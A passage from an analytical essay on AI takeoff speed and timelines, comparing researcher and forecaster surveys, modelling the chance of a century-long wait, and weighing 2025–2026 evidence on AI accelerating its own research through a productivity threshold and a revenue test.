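| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

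Whenever *σ* is below 1, adding labour alone can't speed up research beyond a certain limit, so Erdil's point holds even if researchers find some ways round the shortage. But that limit may be too high to keep a takeoff slow. If *σ* is 0.83, for example, a hundred times the labour makes research six times as fast, which compresses ten years of progress into twenty months.

Human judgement is an especially unreliable bottleneck because a company can choose to remove it. In the ten-week project, research almost doubles in speed when the company lets AI judge the results, even though the AI gets no better at thinking or programming. Christiano expects this step to be small because he thinks that when people leave the process altogether, they will still be improving the output modestly, not holding it back. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly described how people stopped using horses for transport.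 A company that hands decisions to AI one at a time would speed up in small steps, while one that insists on human approval until a rival overtakes it might drop the requirement all at once.

The two weeks of experiments are harder to shorten, because the company has to either find experiments that need less computing power or get more chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

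## How likely a century-long wait is, on current forecasts

Someone who believes in a gradual takeoff can still expect superintelligence very soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows AI development down. Erdil, who doubts that software alone could drive an explosion, is much more cautious, but his median date for full automation is still 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. This means he thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after it.

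### The newest forecasts

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It collected the newest answers, reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026 (dates from Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). About 10 per cent of those invited replied. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their work. The answers also predate all AI developments in 2025 and 2026.

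The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has more recent answers, from the spring of 2026. It compares a panel of experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In July 2026, about 1,900 people were predicting when the first general AI system would arrive on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report from Playtech, covers a much smaller survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026.

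The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which an intelligence explosion takes place in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest views of the group's members. *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives Alexander's dates.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
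| 1,580 AI researchers, as reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| The same survey | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2098 |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens by then |
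| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | As above | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens by then |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car and does well on tests of knowledge and programming | 50% by October 2032 |
| Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
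| 103 AI researchers, as reported by Playtech | October 2026 | AI considerably exceeds the best experts in a wide range of fields | 12.7% say more than 25 years away |
| Lifland and colleagues, six authors | November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, speaking to Patel | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | 10–20% within three years |
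| Kokotajlo, speaking to Patel | November 2026 | As above | Over 50% within three years |

Most of these dates are for some version of AGI. The Cybernews question is the closest to being about superintelligence, but 5.9 per cent of respondents said such AI already exists, so some of them must have had a weak version in mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is easy to misread, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that an 80 per cent chance, and half of 80 is 40, so they put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40 per cent. Their overall median must be somewhat later. The remaining 20 per cent covers AGI in the next century and AGI that never comes. Some of it falls between 2100 and 2126, so these experts leave a little under 20 per cent for an AGI more than a hundred years away. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions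 don't combine exactly.)

The same experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2030. They evidently think AI will still lack a great deal at that point. The AI Futures Project expects the rest to follow within a year or two.

Many of the forecasts are also conditional. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science continues undisrupted, and Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. A war or an international ban could therefore delay AI far beyond these dates. But a century-long ban would need a great deal of preparation, so anyone relying on one has a reason to start preparing early.

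### A century for every occupation

The latest date in the table is the best survey evidence for a very long wait. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a 2023 median forecast of 2116, then 93 years away, for machines that could do every occupation. By the end of 2024 the median had fallen to 2098, which is 72 years from 2026.

| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
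|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2116 | 55 years |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which the median answer was 100 years. The later dates come from combining everyone's answers into one forecast, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

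In every survey, the occupations date is more than half a century later than the tasks date, although taken literally it should be the same or earlier. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation.

AI Impacts asked some participants about tasks and others about occupations, so the 56-year difference doesn't mean that any individual researcher was inconsistent. But with so many respondents, luck is unlikely to explain a difference that large. AI Impacts says the reason is unclear, though the definitions and the way it asked the questions may account for part of it.

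The wording probably affects the answers a good deal. People asked about occupations first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would learn. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon will think of obstacles that someone asked about "every task" would not. This fits Hanson's view that people are overconfident about distant things until they consider the details, and is a reason to take the later date seriously.

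Respondents may also have forecast when machines will be adopted, although the definition covers only when they could be built. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the occupations date as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability. If even specialists read the question that way, many of the researchers probably did too, and thought of licensing laws or of patients who prefer a human doctor. In that case, 2098 is partly a forecast of how soon society will accept the machines, and AI could become superintelligent long before then.

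In *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people, including AI research, to exist for two generations without taking over the remaining jobs. It is hard to see how the takeover could be delayed that long unless people deliberately held the AI back.

Nobody has shown that one question is right and the other wrong, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 answers to both. The pooled forecast gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. This seems a better summary than either date alone, though the 2024 answers would presumably bring its dates forward by some years. Even the pooled forecast gives a less than 20 per cent chance that AGI is more than a century away.

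### What a median of 100 years leaves open

Suppose a planner accepts the longest of these dates and puts the median at 100 years. That still doesn't settle how likely an early arrival is. If the chance is the same every year, then

chance of arrival within *t* years = 1 − 2^(−*t*/100)

This gives a 6.7 per cent chance of arrival within ten years and a 12.9 per cent chance within twenty. If the dates instead follow a bell curve centred on 100 years with a standard deviation of 20 years, arrival within twenty years is four standard deviations early and has a chance of about 1 in 30,000.

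The last column of the table below is for a planner who is sure that progress is smooth but unsure how long it will take. This planner thinks the average wait is equally likely to be 30, 100 or 170 years. Each average has a bell curve around it, with a standard deviation of a fifth of that average. The overall median is still about 100 years.

| Arrival within | Same chance every year | One bell curve | Three possible bell curves |
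|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.7% | Under 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 20 years | 12.9% | 0.003% | 1.6% |
| 30 years | 19% | 0.02% | 17% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.6% | 33% |

To justify the single bell curve, a planner would have to know how much work remains and how fast it will go, with a combined error of only about 20 per cent. Nobody knows either nearly that accurately. The median date for occupations moved by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a standard deviation of 20 years is too small.

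The combined answers from 2023 look much more like a constant yearly chance than a bell curve. The median for occupations was 93 years away. A constant yearly chance with that median reaches 10 per cent after about 14 years, in 2037, which matches the researchers' own 10 per cent date. For tasks, the same calculation gives late 2026 or early 2027, and their date was 2027. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years would have put the 10 per cent date for occupations around 2090.

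Part of that spread comes from disagreement between researchers rather than from each researcher's own uncertainty. In the 2016 survey, the median researcher put the chance of machines able to do every occupation at 10 per cent after 50 years, 50 per cent after 100 and 90 per cent after 200. Someone with those views thinks such machines are very unlikely within 20 years. But a planner who can't tell which researchers are right should use the spread of the whole group's forecasts, which gives an early date a much higher probability.

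A constant yearly chance isn't quite right either. It gives AGI the same chance of arriving in 2126 as in 2027, if it hasn't arrived already. Chips, data and research build up over time, which should make the chance rise, but it could also fall. Astral Codex Ten mentions a shortage of computing power that may begin around 2028 and could slow progress more than expected. If growth in computing power has driven most of the recent gains, AGI would be unusually likely to arrive in the next few years, and the wait could be long if it doesn't.

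The defensible forecast therefore spreads the probability widely, with a real chance in every decade, including this one. How much of that probability falls in the next ten years depends on whether a few discoveries could be enough, as in Byrnes's account, or whether thousands of small steps will be needed, as Hanson expects. This difference hardly matters from about thirty years on. Even with Hanson's smooth progress throughout, the chance within thirty years is 17 per cent, as the last column shows.

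The same method gives a rough chance that AGI is more than a century away. If the yearly chance is constant and AGI hasn't arrived by 2026, the chance that it arrives after 2126 is about 2 per cent using the 2042 median for tasks, and about 39 per cent using the 2098 median for occupations.

### How long the takeoff would have to last

If AGI came in 2040, the takeoff would have to last 86 years for superintelligence to arrive as late as 2126. It would have to last 76 years if AGI came in 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's median, and 94 years if it came in 2032, the Metaculus date. Only the occupations date of 2098 would allow a much shorter takeoff, of 28 years.

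Few people who have given numbers expect a takeoff to last anywhere near a century. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median researcher gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. Half of those asked thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, so many researchers who doubted an explosion still seem to have expected progress to speed up dramatically within those thirty years.

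Alexander has directly estimated the gap between AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and two more advanced levels, giving separate figures for each. At the lower level, AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields, though not necessarily the same AI in each. At the higher level, an AI given control of laboratories and factories could advance technology by a century in a year.

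| Gap from AGI to | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than the top geniuses | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI that advances technology a century in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

He expects a short gap mainly because AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in many fields. The step from expert to genius is smaller, so it should take less time, as it did in chess and Go. Self-improvement could shorten the gap further.

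He also gives reasons it might be longer. AI learns from human work, and little of that work is at the very highest level. A system may beat experts in a contest by being far better at some things while still hopeless at others, but reaching the level of a genius may require it to fix every weakness. Technological development adds a further delay, because people usually have to use one generation of machines widely before they can see how to build the next.

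Alexander gives no figures beyond 50 years, but his can be extrapolated. For the higher level, each figure is five times the one before. If the chances follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits all three figures exactly, the chance of a gap longer than 86 years is about 18 per cent. For the lower level, the same kind of curve, fitted to his upper two figures, gives a chance of about 1 per cent.

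Superintelligence lies somewhere between his two levels. It doesn't require the higher one, a century of new technology in a year, so the chance that it takes a century to arrive is probably well below 18 per cent. Even if the higher level does take a century, AI would most likely have been smarter than the best scientists for decades by then, so a planner who had put off all preparation until 2126 would still have been badly wrong.

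If superintelligence does take a century, the most likely reason is therefore that AGI itself arrives late. Given the forecasts above, a total probability of 5 to 20 per cent for a wait that long seems reasonable. A much higher estimate would require trusting the question about occupations over the one about tasks, or agreeing with a sceptic such as Hanson, who expects AGI around 2150.

### How well such forecasts have done

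Forecasts of new technology have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told an audience that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was talking moonshine. The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech the next day and, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. Physicists built the first reactor nine years later. Rutherford's expertise didn't help him because the missing step was an idea nobody had yet had.

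AI forecasts have also been too early. In a famous example from 1965, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they couldn't come close. Simon was an expert too, and he was working on the programs that had impressed him. His mistake is a reason to be cautious about confident predictions that superintelligence will arrive within two years.

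Forecasters can extrapolate something measurable instead of guessing when a breakthrough will come. Cotra's 2020 report used "biological anchors", which are estimates of how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. She projected when somebody could afford that much and arrived at a median of about 2050 for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Two years later she moved her median to 2040, though it is still too early to know whether 2050 was wrong. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence now "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

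In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for AI to be able to do every task also moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. Since eight years had passed as well, the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. If researchers had used all the available evidence in 2016, their date would have been as likely to move later as earlier. One long shift doesn't prove that they were too cautious, and they may have overreacted to chatbots in 2023, when most of the change occurred. Still, the surveys don't support the view that AI researchers always promise too much.

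Over shorter periods, the evidence is mixed. Todd found most forecasters too cautious, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they had overestimated progress, although its author saw little reason for them as a group to change their minds. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. The author also notes that someone can expect both rapid benchmark gains and a late AGI if they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Missing a benchmark forecast by a few points is therefore weak evidence about whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2100.

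The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts in public. Its scenario, AI 2027, put the intelligence explosion in 2027. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tracks the median AGI forecast of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario. His median moved from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 that November, and was still 2035 in January 2026.

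The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. By November, all three thought that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027.

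A report by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, changed their minds most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mainly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of their original scenario, which in December they had thought was years too early. Less than three months before the report, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent.

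The new dates are less independent than they appear. The group tried several simple extrapolations, and each gave a date between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the replacement of human researchers. But each also assumes that a recent trend will continue, and the METR report influenced the final forecast most. Mother Jones notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from that report, so outsiders can't check it. Most people in the small circle that worries about AI takeover still think the extreme dangers are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

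Some people outside that circle have moved closer to its view. Patel spent a year and a half arguing that AI systems are less useful because they learn poorly on the job, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he says he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Erdil has moved much less, and told Patel that the evidence for a software explosion is still too weak to justify high confidence. Yet the lowest estimate in that debate was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an explosion within three years, and the highest was better than even. Patel reports that both men think the situation is serious enough to need a plan.

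Ten months before the November forecast, Lifland's median for AGI was 2035. He and his colleagues now give AGI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, and they could easily push their forecast several years later if the METR estimate turns out to be wrong. Even people who study the question full time change their dates within a year, so it is risky to rely on a date of 2126 for a century.

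## What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 says about takeoff speed

In the report that moved so many forecasts, METR tried to measure how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, which is what the theories of takeoff disagree about. Until 2025, people outside the AI companies had very little evidence on this. Since then, the companies have begun to publish figures on how they use AI in their own research, and outsiders have begun to check them. AI clearly does a lot of this work now, but it is much less clear how much this speeds up the research.

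### How much of AI research AI now does

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on how much AI contributes to its research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company graded the work on a scale devised by Epoch, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26 per cent of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

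Anthropic worked these shares out from its own records, including office chat messages, and says in its post on the index that its own models made the ratings. Even an accurate share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly, and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. But the amount of work isn't fixed. In August about 30,000 agents, AI systems that work through a task by themselves, were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Some may have been doing things nobody would have paid a person to do, which would raise the share without speeding up anything important.

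People also have to check what the agents produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes so much more code than before.

OpenAI similarly reported in September 2026 that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data less favourably. He finds that between June and October, the length of the tasks its systems completed 80 per cent of the time in real work at the company grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark had implied. He attributes the gap to benchmarks needing tasks a program can mark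 right or wrong, while most real work is messier. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released anything as detailed, so his criticism doesn't directly contradict METR's report.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, run from outside the AI companies, of whether agents can complete whole research projects. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given research questions from unpublished work. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but the failure is consistent with Anthropic's own comparison, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. It found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Making a good choice at a single decision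 point is easier than carrying a project through to a result that specialists accept.

METR has also measured what happens when agents get more money to spend on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People who had contributed to this work suggested that human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements for less than that, but after a few thousand dollars they had nearly stopped finding new ones. This was a single run on one problem, but if it is typical, a company can't get unlimited research by running more agents and has to wait for better ones.

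### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues combine several such measurements in one calculation. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if nobody added any researchers or chips, which is the same as asking whether *r* in the growth equation is above 1. Their version of the condition uses quantities that a company could measure:

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

- *a* is the return to research, or how much faster software efficiency grows when research effort grows faster.
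- *b* is the gain in research effort from one more unit of AI capability.
- *c* is the gain in capability from more efficient software.

For *a*, they assume that software efficiency triples every year. The research effort behind it has also roughly tripled every year, judging by staff numbers at the leading companies and the supply of AI chips. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives *a* = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

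For *c*, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Models trained with *e* (about 2.7) times as much computing power tend to score about 6.5 points higher. They assume that making software more efficient by the same factor helps as much, since software that is twice as efficient can do twice as much on the same chips. That makes *c* about 6.5.

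There is almost no evidence on *b*, so they solve for the value it would need:

*b* > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

One more point on the index therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Suppose efficiency has just tripled, which adds about seven points. The next tripling will take as long as the last one only if research effort triples too. If the company hires nobody and buys no chips, the whole increase has to come from better AI, so each of the seven points must raise research effort by about 15 per cent, continuously compounded. If each point raises it by more than that, every tripling comes sooner than the one before.

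Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues look back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool Claude Code. Studies at the time had not established that AI made engineers any faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If their productivity went from 1 to 4 over 16 points, then

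gain per point = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

This is 9 per cent, a little over half the threshold at which the loop would sustain itself. The engineers would have had to become almost twelve times as productive to reach that threshold over the same 16 points.

### How far the two numbers could move

Both numbers are rough. The threshold depends on how fast software efficiency and research effort are growing, and published estimates of efficiency growth run from about 2.5 to 10 times a year for the most advanced models. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on AI that writes code had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they don't know how large that share has become. The table shows how the threshold changes.

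| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Threshold if research effort triples each year | Threshold if research effort grows fivefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% | 27% |
| 3 times | 15% | 23% |
| 3.5 times | 13% | 20% |
| 10 times | 7% | 11% |

In the bottom row, the 9 per cent estimate is above one threshold and just below the other. The tenfold figure comes from Anson Ho of Epoch, who tried to count gains from every stage of development. If he is right about efficiency and research effort is only tripling, AI progress may already be sustaining its own acceleration.

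But the 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would give 2 to 4 per cent per point. Faster engineers also don't speed up the experiments, as the bottleneck argument predicts. Salaries have made up roughly a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour's share of research effort is the same, quadrupling its productivity multiplies the total by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. This lowers the gain to about 3 per cent per point, roughly a fifth of the threshold.

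In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam reaches a similar conclusion. He calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and he expects very rapid progress without an explosion. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

The estimate could also be too low because it averages over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If the engineers had gained nothing from the first eight points and everything from the last eight, the average would be the same, but the recent gain would be 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

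The calculation also assumes a fixed number of chips, but in reality better AI brings in money to buy more. Progress could therefore speed up for a time even if the software loop is too weak to cause this alone.

A company could settle much of this by giving its newest model to some research teams, chosen at random, and the previous model to others, then comparing how much research they get done. If randomized trials are too expensive, companies could at least ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to publish how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024, which would help pin down the growth in efficiency, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. No public data exists on how they divide this spending.

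Some of this may become public. InfoCom reports that in October 2026 researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments make companies report their pace of progress, how they divide their research spending and the share of research they have automated. The first two would help determine the threshold. The share of automated research would not measure how much a better model adds. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', so an independent evaluator could soon be able to run the trial.

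### The public index and METR's report

If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, the best score on Epoch AI's index should be rising faster and faster. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found one acceleration, in April 2024, after which the best score rose by around 15 points a year, about 90 per cent faster than before. The rate has been roughly steady since then. In September 2026 Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later the score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

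Ordinary growth in inputs would produce roughly a straight line. Training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 6.5 points for each factor of *e*, that adds about 10 points a year, and a yearly tripling of software efficiency adds another 7. The total of 17 is slightly above the actual rate, so the index shows no sign that AI is speeding up progress. But the public knows little about how much computing power companies have used for training since 2024. If its growth has slowed, something else has kept the line straight, and AI's help with research is an obvious candidate.

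METR's report on Anthropic is relevant because METR saw data that the public can't. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of an acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, is due to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the company would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast. That is far less than the engineers' fourfold gain, but close to the factor of 1.6 that follows if labour is a third of research effort.

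METR measured progress on Anthropic's internal index, though, and the acceleration doesn't show in Epoch's public one. Anthropic could have sped up while its competitors didn't. Its models should then soon take a clear lead, because a year at double the usual pace would put them about 15 points ahead, nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. OpenAI still had the top score in September 2026. If OpenAI had sped up just as much, scores on Epoch's index should have started rising faster by then, and they hadn't. Anthropic may also have unreleased models that are well ahead, or its internal index may give more weight to the skills that Claude has been gaining fastest. New releases over the next year should show which explanation is right.

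*Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the new forecasts, questions why a few points on Anthropic's chart changed so many minds when the companies had already been describing much the same pace. Small errors in estimating acceleration also produce large errors in the forecast date. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes an argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that progress has accelerated, but point out that each unit of it has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

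Other companies have since claimed the same effect. According to *2027*, a personal blog post, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was getting onto the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement, and in November OpenAI rated a new model, Astra 6.2, "High" for its ability to improve AI. Neither statement includes a rate of progress to compare with the threshold.

### A test based on revenue

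In 2023 Christiano proposed a test that needs no access to the companies. If takeoff is gradual, AI should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth begins. If takeoff is sudden, it could begin while AI earns much less, anywhere from $10 million a year ("ten people in a basement") to $10 trillion. Suppose that every tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the start of a sudden takeoff. There are six such steps. Each one that AI revenue passes without a takeoff removes a sixth of the probability that the sudden view had spread over the range, while the gradual view loses nothing. The evidence then favours a gradual takeoff by

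odds = 1 / (1 − share of the range used up)

Christiano guessed that large general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of about $135 billion a year, according to press reports. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, relied on a single unnamed source.

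| AI revenue per year | Share of the range used up | Odds in favour of gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 33% | 1.5 to 1 |
| $10 billion | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| $100 billion | 67% | 3 to 1 |
| $135 billion | 69% | 3.2 to 1 |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6 to 1 |

The result hardly depends on the exact revenue. If OpenAI earned only $40 billion, the odds would still favour the gradual view by 3 to 1. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the gradual one about 76 per cent, and someone who had given it 10 per cent should raise that to about 26 per cent.

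Byrnes objected to the test when Christiano proposed it. He doesn't count language models as early versions of AGI, so his belief in a sudden takeoff implies nothing about how much revenue they generate. He compared the test to using the conservation of energy to predict the half-life of tritium. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a sudden takeoff is at least predicting that lesser AI won't transform the world first, and has to set some limit on how much it will change the world.

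Byrnes also thought it had been obvious for decades that ordinary AI could earn billions, since translation alone was a $60 billion industry. If so, the bottom of Christiano's range never contained much probability. If the range starts at $10 billion instead of $10 million, revenue of $135 billion gives odds of only 1.6 to 1. If it starts at $1 trillion, the test has not yet begun. Christiano conceded that this kind of evidence could never favour the sudden view, because revenue can only rule out more of that view's range until a takeoff happens. This seems acceptable for a test, but the odds of 3 to 1 depend heavily on the starting point, which Christiano chose for the people who hold the sudden view.

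Revenue growth also counts somewhat against him. Revenue rose from $1 billion in 2023 to $135 billion in late 2026, multiplying by four to five each year. In the simple model that adds human output and AI output, AI that grows fourfold a year fails his output test. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue grows around threefold a year, which would be near the borderline, though Anthropic's grows much faster. If revenue keeps growing three- to fivefold a year, it will pass $10 trillion in about three or four years.

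### World output, and what a smooth start leaves open

So far AI has had little measurable effect on world output. AI revenue of $135 billion is roughly a thousandth of that output. Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. Christiano's four-year doubling of world output would need growth of 19 per cent every year.

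There may not be time for world output to double over four years before it starts doubling annually. If annual doubling starts in January 2030, a slow takeoff would require output to double between January 2026 and January 2030. With growth of 3 per cent in 2026, output would need to grow by about 25 per cent in each of the next three years. People who expect superintelligence before 2030, and explosive growth soon afterwards, are therefore predicting a fast takeoff by this definition. The same would be true if superintelligence arrived within a year, to which Christiano himself gives a one in three chance.

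Steady progress today also doesn't rule out the loop crossing the threshold later. Nobody has measured how quickly the gain per point is rising, but the invented example in the table shows how much it matters. In it, the strength of the loop doubles either every two years or every ten.

| How much stronger the loop has to become | Years to the threshold if its strength doubles every 2 years | If it doubles every 10 years |
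|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.7 | 8 |
| 5 times (Naam's lower figure) | 4.6 | 23 |
| 10 times (Naam's upper figure) | 6.6 | 33 |

If the loop keeps strengthening at either rate, Naam and the others disagree by a few years or decades, not by a century. The loop could also stop strengthening before it reaches the threshold, as the agents suggested when they quickly stalled on NanoGPT. Even if it crossed the threshold, rough measurements might not show this for the first year.

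Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee superintelligence either. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of its own development than with others, which could produce a spurt of growth that ends when the remaining parts limit progress. For instance, if a piece of software already runs at half its theoretical maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency.

Patel expects the change to be abrupt. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports his point that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and has since, by his account, solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 88 hours. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and a willingness to try many small ideas. The comparison is weakest where AI research needs long experiments on expensive chips, since a proof doesn't need them.

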